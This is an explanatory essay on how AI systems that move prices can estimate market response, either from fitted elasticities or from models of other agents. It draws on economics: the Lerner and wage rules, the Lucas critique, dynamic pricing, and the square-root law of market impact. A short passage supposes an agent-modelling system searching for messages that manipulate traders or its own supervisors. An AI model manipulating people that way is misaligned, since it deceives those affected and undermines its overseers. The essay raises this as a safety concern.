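# Fitted elasticities and explicit models of other agents in AI systems that move prices

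## What a system must know when its own trades move prices

A price-maker is a buyer or seller whose own trades change the price it gets. A large employer is a price-maker, and so is a fund selling a tenth of a company's shares, but a person buying a loaf of bread is not. Firms that are price-makers increasingly leave their pricing and buying to software, which has to predict how the market will respond to its trades rather than treat the current price as fixed.

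Suppose an AI planner buys copper for a group of factories (the figures are invented). Copper trades at $10,000 a tonne, each tonne is worth $12,000 to the factories, and every thousand tonnes the planner orders raise the price by $20. An order of 50,000 tonnes then costs $11,000 a tonne and leaves a surplus of $50 million. This is the best order size, because one more tonne would cost $11,000 plus two cents extra on each of the other 50,000, for a total of $12,000, which is what the tonne is worth. To find this order size, the planner has to estimate the $20 correctly. If it had estimated $5 instead, it would have ordered 200,000 tonnes, driven the price to $14,000 and lost $400 million.

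A planner can estimate how much its own orders will move a price in two ways. It can place orders of different sizes, record the resulting prices and fit a curve to them. Or it can model the people and firms behind the price: the mines and their costs, the warehouses and their stocks, and the traders who will suspect that a big buyer has arrived and buy ahead of it. The choice matters for AI safety because some researchers want capable systems to hold no detailed models of minds. That restriction would make the planner's estimates only slightly worse if the curve alone captures most of the price response, but possibly much worse if it does not.

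### The terms, with numbers

The planner's rule, a price of $10,000 plus two cents for each tonne ordered, is a response function. It gives the market's price or quantity for each action of the price-maker, without explaining why the market responds that way. The order's market impact is the $1,000 it added to the price. Sellers more often work with an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a one per cent change in price. A shop that raises its price from $100 to $101 and sees weekly sales fall from 1,000 to 980 faces an elasticity of −2.

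A seller with rivals also needs to know its residual demand curve, which gives the quantity left for it at each price after its rivals have supplied theirs. Suppose that at a price of $10 buyers want 1,000 units and the rivals together supply 700, leaving 300 for the seller. At $11 buyers want only 950, and the higher price leads the rivals to supply 750, leaving 200. Total demand falls by 5 per cent but the seller's sales fall by a third, so a seller that relied on the market demand curve would badly underestimate its lost sales.

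Now suppose two shops, A and B, sell competing brands of coffee that cost them nothing. If A charges *a* and B charges *b*, A sells 12 − 2*a* + *b* crates, and B's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. A's revenue is highest at *a* = 3 + *b*/4. This price is A's best response, the action that earns the most given what the others do. For example, if B charges 8, A's best response is to charge 5. When both charge 4, each price is a best response to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and each shop earns 32. If both charged 6, each would earn 36, but either could earn 40.50 by cutting its price to 4.50 while the other stayed at 6. Economists call a price above the Nash equilibrium, such as 6, supra-competitive.

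Markets with price-makers differ in who responds to whom. In a monopoly, one seller sets a price and many small buyers respond to it. In a monopsony, many sellers or workers respond to a single buyer or employer. In an oligopoly, a few sellers respond to one another as well as to the buyers, so each seller's best price depends on the others' prices. It also matters whether oligopolists set prices or quantities, which makes no difference to a monopolist. In bargaining, there is a single counterpart, who may refuse and whose quirks are not averaged out across a crowd.

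### Four levels of knowledge about others

What a price-maker holds about the other participants can be more or less rich. The two coffee shops are enough to show four levels.

1. A curve in one's own action only. While B sits at 4, A observes sales of 16 − 2*a* and correctly sets a price of 4. If B moves to 6, the true line becomes 18 − 2*a* and A's best price 4.50, but A goes on using the old line until it refits.

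2. A curve with rivals' current prices as inputs. A holds the full formula, 12 − 2*a* + *b*, and can adjust to any price of B's as soon as it sees it. It still treats that price as a fact like the weather, unaffected by anything A does.

3. A fitted curve of how rivals react to oneself. A's records show that B's price follows the line *b* = 3 + *a*/4. Putting this into the sales formula gives 15 − 1.75*a*, and A's best price rises to about 4.29, because B will follow it part of the way up. (A seller may also act on a mere guess about that reaction, which economists call a conjecture.)

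4. A model of the rivals' aims and reasoning. A takes B to be maximising its profit, knows B's costs, and derives the line 3 + *a*/4 without needing a record of B's past prices.

Level 4 recommends the same price as level 3 until something changes. If B's supplier starts charging $2 a crate, B's best response becomes 4 + *a*/4. A shop at level 4 can work that out the same morning, while a shop at level 3 has to wait for new data and will misprice in the meantime. In this example, moving from level 2 to level 3 raises A's revenue only from 32 to 32.14, less than half of one per cent, but the gains could be larger in other cases.

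Level 4 also takes a lot of computation. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) describes the usual method, structural estimation. The researcher assigns each agent a decision problem, solves it, compares the resulting behaviour with the data, adjusts the assumed tastes and costs, and repeats the process many times. Even then, the assigned problem may be the wrong one, since a trader may be following a rule of thumb or covering up last month's loss instead of solving it.

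### Reduced form and structural models

Levels 1 to 3 all use relationships fitted to data without a model of the choices that produce them. Such a relationship is usually called a reduced form, while a model that spells out those choices is called structural. In a passage reproduced on the blog Uneasy Money, the economist Tjalling Koopmans complained of colleagues who studied economic variables "as if they were the eruptions of a mysterious volcano", detached from anything known about people's motives.

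*Structural vs. Reduced Form* (Haile 2021), a set of lecture slides, argues that most applied economists misuse these terms. In the textbook definition, a reduced form expresses market outcomes, such as price and quantity, in terms of only unobserved shocks and things determined outside the market, such as wages or the weather. A structural relationship is any feature of the process behind the data that will stay the same under the change one wants to study. A demand curve can therefore be structural without explaining why anyone buys. A system whose trades move prices needs a relationship that stays the same when it acts. Whether it must model other agents to find one is a separate question, and the answer may differ from market to market.

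Even a simple demand curve can't be estimated from records of prices and quantities alone. Haile describes a hypothetical researcher who compares many markets, finds that prices and quantities rise together, and concludes that higher prices increase sales, when strong demand can push up both. The standard remedy is to find something that shifts supply but not demand. The demand slope is then the change in quantity divided by the change in price, as Heckman (1999) explains in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*. If a strike at the mines raises the copper price by $200 and cuts purchases by 1,000 tonnes, buyers buy five fewer tonnes for every extra dollar. A price-maker can also vary its own price or order at random and observe the result, which most economists can't do.

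### Knowing only what the decision needs

In 1953 the economist Jacob Marschak pointed out that many decisions require much less than a full model of the economy. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, calls this Marschak's maxim. A researcher who follows it solves a well-posed problem with minimal assumptions and estimates only the combinations of quantities that the answer depends on.

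Marschak's own example was a sales tax that nobody had yet tried. Suppose buyers take 100 − 5*P* units at a price *P*, and sellers offer 5*P*. The market settles at a price of 10 and a quantity of 50. With a 50 per cent tax, buyers pay 1.5 times what sellers receive. Solving the two equations with that change gives a price of 8 for sellers, 12 for buyers and a quantity of 40. The forecast requires both curves but no account of anyone's reasons, because buyers treat the tax like any other rise in price, and the data already contain rises in price. If the tax had been in force before at the same rate, the curves would be unnecessary too. Heckman calls that case a "table look-up" in his 1999 paper, because the forecast is that what happened last time will happen again. If an outside authority fixed the price and wanted to know the effect on buyers' welfare, the demand curve alone would be enough.

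Under the maxim, the copper planner needs to estimate only one slope and doesn't have to model how copper traders think. But the new action has to resemble something in the record. Marschak assumed the curves were straight lines, so a few observations fixed them everywhere. Heckman notes that without this assumption, past prices must cover the range that the new policy will reach. A planner that has never ordered more than 20,000 tonnes is extrapolating when it orders 50,000. A new kind of change, such as a tax that varies at random in a market that has only had steady taxes, may be impossible to forecast from data.

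### When the curve moves because someone uses it

The Lucas critique describes a worse problem than extrapolation. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) starts from the fact that people choose their behaviour based on what they expect. A fitted relationship therefore summarises behaviour that suited the policy in force when the data were collected. When a policy-maker relies on that relationship to change the policy, people's expectations change, then their behaviour, and so does the relationship itself.

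Lucas's clearest example is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. Earlier researchers had predicted its effect from an equation that treated every tax change as permanent. But governments offered the credit to fight recessions, and firms expected it to lapse. If a subsidy is permanent there is no hurry, whereas one that ends in December is a reason to buy in November. Let *r* be the firm's cost of capital, *d* the yearly depreciation of a machine, *q* the chance that a credit appears next year when there is none now, and *p* the chance that an existing credit continues. Lucas showed that the true effect of switching the credit on, divided by the predicted one, is

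(1 + *r* + (*q* − *p*)(1 − *d*)) / (*r* + *d*).

The ratio is 1 for a credit that is almost never introduced but then becomes permanent (*q* = 0, *p* = 1), so the old prediction was right in that case. With *r* at 14 per cent and *d* at 15 per cent, the ratio is roughly 4.5 for a credit that appears about once in five years and lasts one year, and about 7 for a credit that comes often and never lasts. These figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic delay to reduce them somewhat.

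*The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) points out that the argument applies to any statistical model of economic behaviour, not just those used by governments, and that fitted parameters also drift for other reasons, including outside shocks, new technology and changes of institutions. The coffee shops show what the argument means for a price-maker. Shop A has fitted B's reaction, *b* = 3 + *a*/4, from years in which A simply posted a price. Now A publicly promises to match whatever B charges. The fitted line, which matched the past perfectly, predicts that both prices will stay at 4. But if B believes the promise, it knows that A will charge the same price, so B will sell 12 − *b* crates, and its best price is 6 from the first day of the new policy.

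The obvious defence is to keep refitting, as most commercial software already does. Lucas respected the forecasters' record and granted that refitting works well for short-term forecasting, since people usually change their habits slowly. But he denied that a good forecasting record shows how well a model can predict the effects of a new policy. Some changes, such as a temporary tax surcharge, also make behaviour jump at once, so the curve is refitted only after the mistake has been made.

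After fifty years, economists still disagree about how often the critique matters in practice. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, surveys the evidence from monetary policy, where the fitted relationship at issue is the Phillips curve between inflation and unemployment. Rudebusch found in 2005 that the critique had only modest importance for the models central banks use, but Lindé had argued in 2001 that the usual test could not detect the problem in samples of realistic size. McLeay and Tenreyro argue that the effect is clearly visible in the fitted curve, which flattened because central banks became better at steadying inflation. Vansteenberghe also cites a 1976 result by Thomas Sargent that shows the risk of choosing models by their fit. Two fitted equations can match the past equally well when only one of them would still hold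 after a change of policy, and no amount of data from the old policy can show which one.

However, the critique does not require a full model of everyone's reasoning. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) builds on recent theory showing that, for a large class of models with forward-looking people, a policy-maker can find the best policy using a forecast of what happens if policy stays the same, together with the measured effects of past surprise changes in policy. Marschak's maxim therefore holds in these models despite Lucas's objection.

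Montiel Olea and colleagues contribute a warning about noisy estimates. Suppose an actor wants to shift some outcome by 10, and each unit of action truly shifts it by 1, but the actor's estimate is 0.25 with a standard error of 0.5. Taking the estimate at face value leads to an action of 10/0.25 = 40, which overshoots by 30. The cautious rule they recommend multiplies the target by the estimate and divides by the sum of the squared estimate and the squared standard error, which here gives an action of 8. Small estimated effects are dangerous because they lead to large actions, which is how the copper planner lost $400 million when it mistook $20 for $5. The face-value rule can do worse than taking no action. With one policy instrument and two or more targets, the cautious rule's worst-case expected loss is at most about 10 per cent above the lowest that any rule can guarantee. Part of what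 looks like a failure to understand other people may therefore be a failure to allow for one's own measurement error, which is much easier to correct.

### Two meanings of "safe"

When people say a curve-fitting system is safer than one that models minds, they may mean either that the curve-fitting system has no knowledge of minds that it could use to manipulate people, or that its trading does not harm the market.

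Explicit models of other agents raise a worry about manipulation. A model good enough to predict how a copper trader will respond to a large order is probably also good enough to predict how that trader will respond to a false rumour, a flattering message or a threat. A system that already searches possible orders for the most profitable one could search possible messages in the same way, and the people it could learn to influence include its supervisors. A fitted elasticity, which relates tonnes to dollars, can't be used this way because it doesn't represent what anyone believes or fears.

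A system can harm a market without modeling any other agent. If the copper planner had ignored its own effect on the price, it would have kept buying until the price reached $12,000, at 100,000 tonnes. Because it accounted for that effect, it stopped at 50,000. If the price line reflects what the copper costs its sellers, the planner and the sellers together lost $25 million in gains from the trades that didn't happen, and the sellers also received $1,000 less for each tonne they did sell. The planner did this at level 1, using a single fitted slope and no information about who the sellers were. The eight cases, which range from a monopolist's price to one-to-one bargaining, therefore test both meanings of "safe".

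## A single seller and a single employer

A seller with no rivals and thousands of small buyers is the easiest case for a fitted demand curve. No buyer is big enough to bargain, so each one either buys at the posted price or doesn't. At a given price, the seller's profit depends only on how many buy. The seller doesn't need to know why a customer leaves, because it loses the same profit whether the customer thought the price was unfair or was short of money.

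### The pricing rule

Suppose each unit costs *c* to make and sells at a price *p*, and let *e* be the elasticity of demand without its minus sign. If the seller raises its price by one per cent, it earns one per cent of *p* more on every unit it still sells. It also loses *e* per cent of its sales, and with each lost sale a margin of *p* − *c*. At the best price the gain and the loss cancel, so *p* = *e*(*p* − *c*), or

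(*p* − *c*)/*p* = 1/*e*.

Economists call this the Lerner rule. With a cost of 10 and an elasticity of 3, the margin should be a third of the price, which makes the best price 15. (The rule needs an elasticity above 1. Below that, every price rise pays.)

If the elasticity is 3 at every price but the seller fits 2.5, it charges 16.67. Its sales fall by 27 per cent, but its margin rises by a third, from 5 to 6.67, so it loses only about 2.8 per cent of its profit. The loss is small because the profit curve is flat at its top, where the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. A fitted elasticity of 2.75 would cost the seller 0.6 per cent of its profit, one of 2 would cost 16 per cent, and one of 1.5 would cost half. The copper planner's slope was wrong by a factor of four, which is far outside the flat region.

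### The wage rule

The same reasoning works for an employer. Let MRP be the marginal revenue product, the revenue that one more worker brings in, and let *h* be the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, the percentage by which its workforce grows when it alone raises its wage *w* by one per cent. That rise costs the firm one per cent of *w* for each worker it already has, and attracts *h* per cent more workers, who each bring in MRP − *w*. The two balance when *w* = *h*(MRP − *w*), so

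*w* = MRP × *h*/(1 + *h*).

With an MRP of 50 and *h* = 4, the best wage is 40.

Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, describes the core of the theory as a mapping from workers' outside options to wages. An outside option is a worker's best alternative to the job, including staying at home. If people accept any wage that beats their outside option, the supply curve shows how many have options below each wage. Very different situations can produce the same curve. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, show that a shortage of other employers, workers' differing tastes in jobs and the difficulty of finding another job all affect the single number *h*. A manager can estimate *h* by paying randomly chosen groups different wages and comparing how many people each wage attracts, without knowing which of these causes is present.

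The rule assumes that the wage is the employer's only instrument and that it affects only how many people work there. If better pay also makes people work harder, a firm that tracks only headcount will misjudge the effect of a wage change. The firm still doesn't need a theory of motivation if it records both output and headcount at each wage.

Wages provide some evidence that small errors in setting them cost employers little. In American survey data for 2016, a wage of $10.00 was about 50 times as common as one of $9.90 or $10.10. Dube, Manning and Naidu, in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, tested whether workers caused this bunching by randomising pay just above and below round numbers. They found no jump in people's willingness to work at the round figure, and concluded that employers were rounding. They estimated that this cost those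 employers between 1 and 5 per cent of profits.

Such mistakes cost the employers little because they have market power. Firms with less power over the price lose more from an error of the same percentage. With an MRP of 50 and *h* = 4, the best wage is 40, and paying 42 reduces profit by less than 3 per cent. If *h* were 20, the best wage would be 47.62, and overpaying by the same 5 per cent would raise the wage to 50 and leave no profit.

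### What field experiments have found

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where employers post small tasks, such as labelling images, at a fixed payment. Experiments there have found a low *h*, even though workers can switch between employers in seconds, which one would expect to make it very high. In one experiment, which Caldwell and colleagues describe, researchers posted 5,500 image-tagging tasks. Workers who finished a screening task could then choose whether to label more images, at a randomly chosen rate between 5 and 15 cents each. Higher rates attracted hardly any more people, and *h* was around 0.1. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) reports about the same figure from five experiments with randomised pay and from a large collection of tasks posted on the site.

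With an *h* of 0.1, the wage rule sets pay at one-eleventh of what the work is worth. An employer would be rash to pay that little, because the rule assumes the elasticity is still 0.1 at the recommended wage, which may be far below any wage the experiment tried.

*Outside Options and Labor Supply* (Caldwell and Oehlsen, 2026) gives a more recent estimate, combining randomised pay rises for Uber drivers with differences in their access to a competing platform, Lyft. An earlier version, *Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap* (Caldwell and Oehlsen, 2018), gives details of the design. Randomly chosen drivers could opt in to 25 to 39 per cent higher hourly earnings for one week. Some of them owned cars too old for Lyft to accept, so comparing them with the other drivers isolated the effect of access to Lyft. In the 2026 results, access to a single rival nearly doubles the elasticity, and the implied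 gap between a driver's pay and marginal product falls from 68 per cent to about 50 per cent. Under the wage rule, those gaps correspond to *h* values of roughly a half and one, respectively.

Estimates for other jobs differ so much that an employer can't take its elasticity from someone else's study. Across the 73 studies that Caldwell and colleagues collected, the median estimate is 1.9 and the mean is 3.0. Omberg (2023), in *Estimating the elasticity of labor supply to a firm*, posted identical restaurant jobs at different wages in similar areas and found an elasticity between 11.6 and 20.9, which implies wages of 92 to 95 per cent of marginal product.

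It also has to measure for long enough, because people take time to change jobs. Caldwell and colleagues cite work by Bassier and Manning in which *h* was between 1 and 2 in the short run but between 4 and 6 in the long run. Suppose an employer with an MRP of 50 runs a brief trial, measures *h* as 1.5 and sets a wage of 30. If the long-run figure is 5, the best wage is 41.67, and at 30 the firm will eventually earn less than half the profit it would earn at that wage. A curve that includes time since the wage change would fix this without any model of what workers think.

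### Learning the curve without getting stuck

A seller can try to learn a demand curve while selling by fitting it to all past sales, charging the price that looks best, adding the new sale to the data and repeating. This method can settle on a wrong price and stay there. *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014) cites a consultants' report that the method was common practice in many industries and that pricing executives rarely experimented.

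Suppose a seller has no costs and its true daily sales are 120 − 10*p*. Its best price is 6, which brings in 360 a day. But a few unusual days at the start lead it to fit the line 80 − 5*p*. On that line the best price is 8, with expected sales of 40, which is also the true average at that price. Sales match the forecast every day, apart from some noise, so the seller sees no reason to change its price and keeps earning 320 a day, 11 per cent less than it could. More data won't help, because all of it comes from the one price where the two lines cross.

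den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, proved that with straight-line demand and normally distributed noise, a seller who follows this method has a positive chance of never reaching the best price. The proof covers only the case where the price gets stuck at the highest level the seller allows, which a human manager would probably notice. However, their simulations suggest that the price can also settle in the middle of the range, and that it practically never settles on the right one.

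Their remedy is to keep prices moving. The seller still computes its best guess, but it may not charge a price inside a "taboo interval" around the average of its past prices. If the guess falls inside the interval, the seller charges the best price outside it. The interval shrinks as data accumulate. In Keskin and Zeevi's version, its width is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of periods, so a seller who must start at least $1 away from the average needs to be only 10 cents away after 10,000 periods.

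Researchers measure such methods by regret, the expected revenue lost compared with a seller who knew the demand curve from the start. If a seller stays stuck at a wrong price, regret grows in proportion to the number of periods *T*. Keskin and Zeevi proved that no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the square root of *T*, and that methods with enough price variation come very close to that rate. For those methods, quadrupling the selling time roughly doubles the regret.

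The square root arises because the profit curve is flat at its peak. A price slightly away from the best one loses an amount of profit that is about the square of the distance, so experiments whose squared distances add up to *S* lose about *S*. The estimated best price then has a squared error of about 1/*S*, which loses about *T*/*S* over all *T* periods. The total loss, *S* + *T*/*S*, is smallest when *S* is the square root of *T*.

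Some prior knowledge greatly reduces the revenue a seller loses while learning. A bank that has charged the same interest rate for years knows one point on its demand curve very well and has to learn only the slope. Keskin and Zeevi show that its regret can grow with just the logarithm of *T*, because the bank learns something from charging any rate other than the old one, including the best rate. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) covers a seller that already knows how sensitive buyers are to price and has to learn only how much they want the product. That seller needs no price experiments, because its choice of price doesn't affect what it learns.

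A seller can also set prices knowing less than these methods assume. *Parameter-Adaptive Dynamic Pricing* (Gong and Zhang, 2025) doesn't require demand to follow a straight line or any other known formula. Using only prices and sales, its program divides the price range into intervals, fits a separate smooth curve in each, and favours prices where revenue might still be high.

### Buyers who wait for price cuts

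den Boer and Zwart assume that today's sales depend on today's price and nothing else. That is reasonable for milk. It is much less so for things that last, because the buyer can come back next month.

Suppose 100 people each want one copy of a machine that costs nothing to make, and the most they would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100. A price of $50 sells 50 machines and brings in $2,500. If the seller cuts the price to $25 a month later, it sells 25 more and earns another $625. Based on a curve fitted to these sales, the cut appears to add revenue without losing any. But once buyers know the pattern, those who would have paid $50 can save $25 by waiting. Unless having the machine a month sooner is worth that much to them, all 75 people who would pay more than $25 wait for the cut. The seller then earns $1,875, less than the $2,500 it would have earned by keeping the price at $50.

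In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase took this argument to its limit. After each sale, a monopolist that sells a durable good gains by cutting its price for the remaining buyers, until the price reaches its cost. Buyers who foresee this refuse to pay much more than cost even on the first day, so the monopolist loses nearly all its market power. Later economists proved versions of this claim, known as the Coase conjecture, for patient buyers and a seller that can change its price very quickly. The effect is weaker if the good wears out or new buyers keep arriving. A seller can also keep its market power by renting the good out, or by promising to refund the difference if it later cuts the price.

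A demand curve that takes past prices into account fixes part of the problem. *Learning to Price with Reference Effects* (2017) studies buyers who compare today's price with past ones. Its program draws one plausible demand curve at random from those that fit the data, plans a series of prices for that curve, and then draws again. The loss grows at about the same rate as it does with buyers who ignore past prices. Similarly, a seller that has tried many patterns of discounts can fit sales to the pattern and find that people learn to wait when discounts are frequent.

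However, past sales can't show how buyers will react to a refund promise that nobody has made before. Their reaction depends on whether they believe the promise, as with the temporary tax credit in Lucas's example. The seller needs some model of buyers' expectations here, but a crude one may be enough. It could assume that buyers as a group expect the discounts they have seen before and trust a refund that the contract guarantees, without modeling any particular buyer.

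### Drivers who game the algorithm

*Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) sets out the model behind the Mechanical Turk estimates. The model assumes "myopic" workers, who accept a task if it pays enough and don't consider how their answer might affect later offers. Some ride-hailing drivers have learned to consider this. In May 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together for a minute or two just before flights landed. The apps registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers then logged back in.

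Besides costing money, this can distort the fitted curve. Suppose 100 drivers are waiting and 80 of them log off. The platform raises pay by 50 per cent and the 80 return. In its records, the number of drivers rose fivefold after a 50 per cent pay rise, which implies an elasticity of about 4, even though all 100 would have worked at the old rate. If the true elasticity is 1, a platform that relied on this estimate would raise normal pay from 50 to 80 per cent of marginal product.

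Random pay rises don't have this flaw, because drivers can't trigger them. The platform could also add sudden mass log-offs to its curve as a separate variable and stop treating them as shortages. Drivers might then log off one at a time, and the platform could refit its curve only after seeing each new tactic. To predict the next tactic, someone has to reason that drivers want higher pay and can talk to each other. The engineer who designs the fare rule could do this, and the pricing system itself would still need no model of drivers.

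### Prices that invite entry

A monopolist's data come from a time without rivals, so its fitted curve contains no sign that a high price might attract one. Access to one competitor nearly doubled the elasticity of Uber's drivers. If a rival's arrival did the same to the seller with a cost of 10, its elasticity would go from 3 to 6 and its best price from 15 to 12. Refitting would reveal the change only after the rival had arrived. (A seller that fails to notice its rival at all has a different problem, which arises with competing sellers.)

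Charging 13 from the start would cost this seller about 8 per cent of its profit, which would be worthwhile if it kept the rival out for years, but it might not. A sensible entrant cares about the price after it enters, so today's low price matters only if the entrant takes it as a sign that the seller has low costs or will fight entry with low prices. A supermarket chain with hundreds of local markets could estimate the effect by recording how often competitors opened nearby at each price level. A firm with a single market has no such record, so it has to think about what the entrant believes. A fitted curve therefore helps a lone firm less with this problem than with the other two.

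### Market power without a model of minds

When the fitted curve works, the firm can fully use its market power. The seller with a cost of 10 and an elasticity of 3 sells 70 per cent fewer units at a price of 15 than it would at 10. The employer with an MRP of 50 and *h* = 4 hires 59 per cent fewer people at a wage of 40 than it would at 50. *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy* (Fisher, 2025) estimates from public data that Uber's power over drivers lowers their earnings by 15 per cent, and finds that platforms with such power don't pass the savings on to customers.

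A firm can go further by fitting a separate curve for each group of workers, and the wage rule then assigns lower pay to groups that are less likely to leave. Caldwell and Oehlsen found in 2018 that male and female drivers were about equally willing to switch platforms, so the rule gave Uber no reason to pay women less. But if the 2026 estimates apply to drivers whose cars are too old for Lyft, the rule would pay them about a third less than other drivers for the same work. A ban on modelling drivers' minds would not prevent this, because the calculation uses only pay, hours and the age of the car.

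## Selling a large block of shares

Researchers have measured with a precision rare in economics how prices respond to large orders, and the shape of the response looks much the same from stock to stock. This is surprising because a fund that sells a large block of shares deals with professional traders, many of whom watch every price change for signs of a big seller. Such traders might be expected to make a fitted curve fail quickly, unlike a monopolist's customers, most of whom pay no attention to one another.

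The fund must decide how fast to sell. If it sells everything at once, it pushes the price down and gets less for its shares. If it spreads the sale over several days, the price may fall for unrelated reasons before the fund has finished. Traders call this the execution problem.

### A schedule built from a few numbers

*Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) divides market impact into two parts. Permanent impact is a drop in price that lasts for the rest of the sale. Temporary impact lowers only the price of the shares sold that day, because the sale uses up the waiting buyers and new ones arrive by the next morning.

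In their example, a fund has five days to sell 1 million shares priced at $50, in a market where 5 million shares change hands daily. Every 100,000 shares it sells lower the price permanently by 2.5 cents and lower that day's sale price by another 25 cents. Selling each share also costs a fixed 6.25 cents, half the gap between the market's buying and selling prices.

Let *X* be the size of the block, *n*₁ to *n*₅ the daily sales, *s* the fixed cost per share, and *g* and *h* the permanent and temporary impact per share sold. The expected cost of the sale is then

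*sX* + ½*gX*² + (*h* − ½*g*)(*n*₁² + *n*₂² + … + *n*₅²).

The first two terms depend only on the size of the block. The schedule affects only the sum of squares, which for a fixed total is smallest when all the daily sales are equal. Moving 100,000 shares from Tuesday to Monday turns two sales of 200,000 into one of 300,000 and one of 100,000, and adds $47,500 to the cost. Selling the same number of shares each day costs $662,500 on average, or 1.3 per cent of the block's value. Selling everything on the first day costs about $2.56 million.

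Selling in equal slices is risky, however, because the share price typically moves by 95 cents a day for reasons unrelated to the sale. This gives the cost of the five-day sale a standard deviation of about $1.04 million. A fund that dislikes risk sells more at the start. With the degree of risk aversion in Almgren and Chriss's example, it would sell about 458,000 shares on the first day, then 252,000, 142,000, 86,000 and 62,000 on the following days. Its expected cost would rise to about $911,000, while the standard deviation would fall to about $600,000.

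The fund can fix this schedule before its first trade, because in the model past price moves don't help predict later ones. Almgren and Chriss also estimated how much a fund could gain if each ten-minute price change partly predicted the next. With the impact figures above, the gain was between $19 and $257 a day, while the sale itself costs more than $130,000 a day.

The formula does not model other traders. Almgren and Chriss explain that people who detect the selling will lower their bids, but calculating the schedule requires only the size of that effect. The schedule also never includes buying shares back during the sale, although other fitted curves can make such round trips look profitable.

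### The square-root law

The straight lines in this model are a simplification. In real markets, the price moves roughly with the square root of the order:

impact = *c* × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume).

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change, and *c* is a constant not far from 1. The stock above has a volatility of 95 cents and a daily volume of 5 million shares. If *c* is 0.84, an order for 50,000 shares, one per cent of the daily volume, moves the price by 8 cents, and an order four times as large moves it by 16 cents. A program that measured the effect of the first order and scaled it in proportion to order size would forecast 32 cents for the second and trade too cautiously.

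The best evidence for the law comes from Japan. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used a record of every order sent to the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, with codes identifying the trading accounts. They combined each account's successive orders in the same direction into one parent order, which is presumably the block the trader set out to trade. They estimated the exponent of the price impact curve, which is 1 for a straight line and 0.5 for a square root.

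Across 2,299 cases (a stock counts separately before and after a 2015 system upgrade), the average exponent was 0.489, or 0.500 after correction for a small bias in the method. The standard deviation was 0.071, compared with 0.062 from chance alone in simulations where every stock had an exponent of exactly one half, so there is little sign of real differences between stocks. The 1,293 most active traders had an average exponent of 0.493. The constant *c* is less uniform, averaging 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across individual traders, so a trading desk still has to estimate its own.

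Sato and Kanazawa also tested two theories that derive impact from the choices of market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell at any moment. The theories predict that the exponent varies between stocks with the sizes of the parent orders or the number of pieces that traders split them into. The data showed no such relationship, so these two models of market makers' reasoning predicted the shape of the curve less well than having no model of it.

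### Scrambling the traders' identities

Even a very regular curve might depend on who is trading. Large orders often come from funds that have researched a company, and the price may move because others respect that research. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The "double" square-root law*, using Tokyo data on 100 heavily traded stocks and funds from 2012 to 2018.

Researchers kept the real sequence of market orders, with its prices, times, sizes and directions, but shuffled the traders' codes among the orders at random. Each code appeared as often as before, but on other traders' orders. They then built parent orders as usual by joining consecutive orders with the same code and direction. Each synthetic parent order therefore combined trades by unrelated traders, with no common plan or information. The synthetic parent orders still moved the price along the same square-root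 curve as the real ones, with the same constant. Tests on stocks in Paris and London gave similar results.

This is encouraging for a program that has to sell a block. The buyers and sellers on the exchange are anonymous, and an order's average effect seems to depend on its size, regardless of why it was placed. Maitrier and colleagues conclude that impact is essentially "mechanical". However, the synthetic orders were generally smaller than the real ones, so the test provides weaker evidence about the very large blocks where impact costs the most.

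The same data suggest how the law arises. A single slice of *q* shares moves the price in proportion to √*q*, and the effect then fades with the square root of the time since the trade. After *N* equal slices, the remaining effects add up to about

√*q* × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√*N*) ≈ 2√*q* × √*N* = 2√(*qN*).

Since *qN* is the whole order, the number of slices drops out. The time taken hardly matters either, as long as the order isn't too large a share of the market's trading. This is hard to reconcile with Almgren and Chriss's model, in which a faster sale always costs more. During the sale, the price also moves with the square root of the amount sold so far, so the seller loses an average of two-thirds of the final price move per share. Doubling the block multiplies the total cost of impact by about 2.8, compared with 4 in the linear model.

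It is less clear why a single slice should have a square-root effect. Maitrier and colleagues suggest that after a purchase, market makers pass the shortage among themselves until the price reaches someone who really wants to sell. If few such sellers wait near the current price and their number grows steadily with distance from it, the total supply within reach grows with the square of the distance. Finding four times as many shares then takes a price move twice as large. People still react to trades in this account. The Tokyo records show dealers raising their prices after each sale, some much more warily than others, and the curve averages over all of them.

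Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found the law in public American data, which do not identify traders. The study covers Apple shares on Nasdaq over 178 trading days from December 2024 to August 2025. It treats any sustained run of mostly one-sided trading as a parent order, which yields 1,012 orders in the first 20 days. The estimated exponent is 0.50, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66, and the estimated *c* is 0.69. The true *c* for a single trader may be only half as large, because a run mixes one trader's orders with those of others who happened to trade in the same direction.

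In Vasaikar's data, price moves matched the direction of the run in 86 per cent of cases, but in only 51 per cent after buying and selling were randomly reassigned. When the order of events was randomised, all 80 attempts to fit the law failed. Direction and sequence therefore matter, even if identity does not. The law's constant also ranged from 0.63 to 1.01 in weekly refits, so the same order could move the price 60 per cent more in one week than in another.

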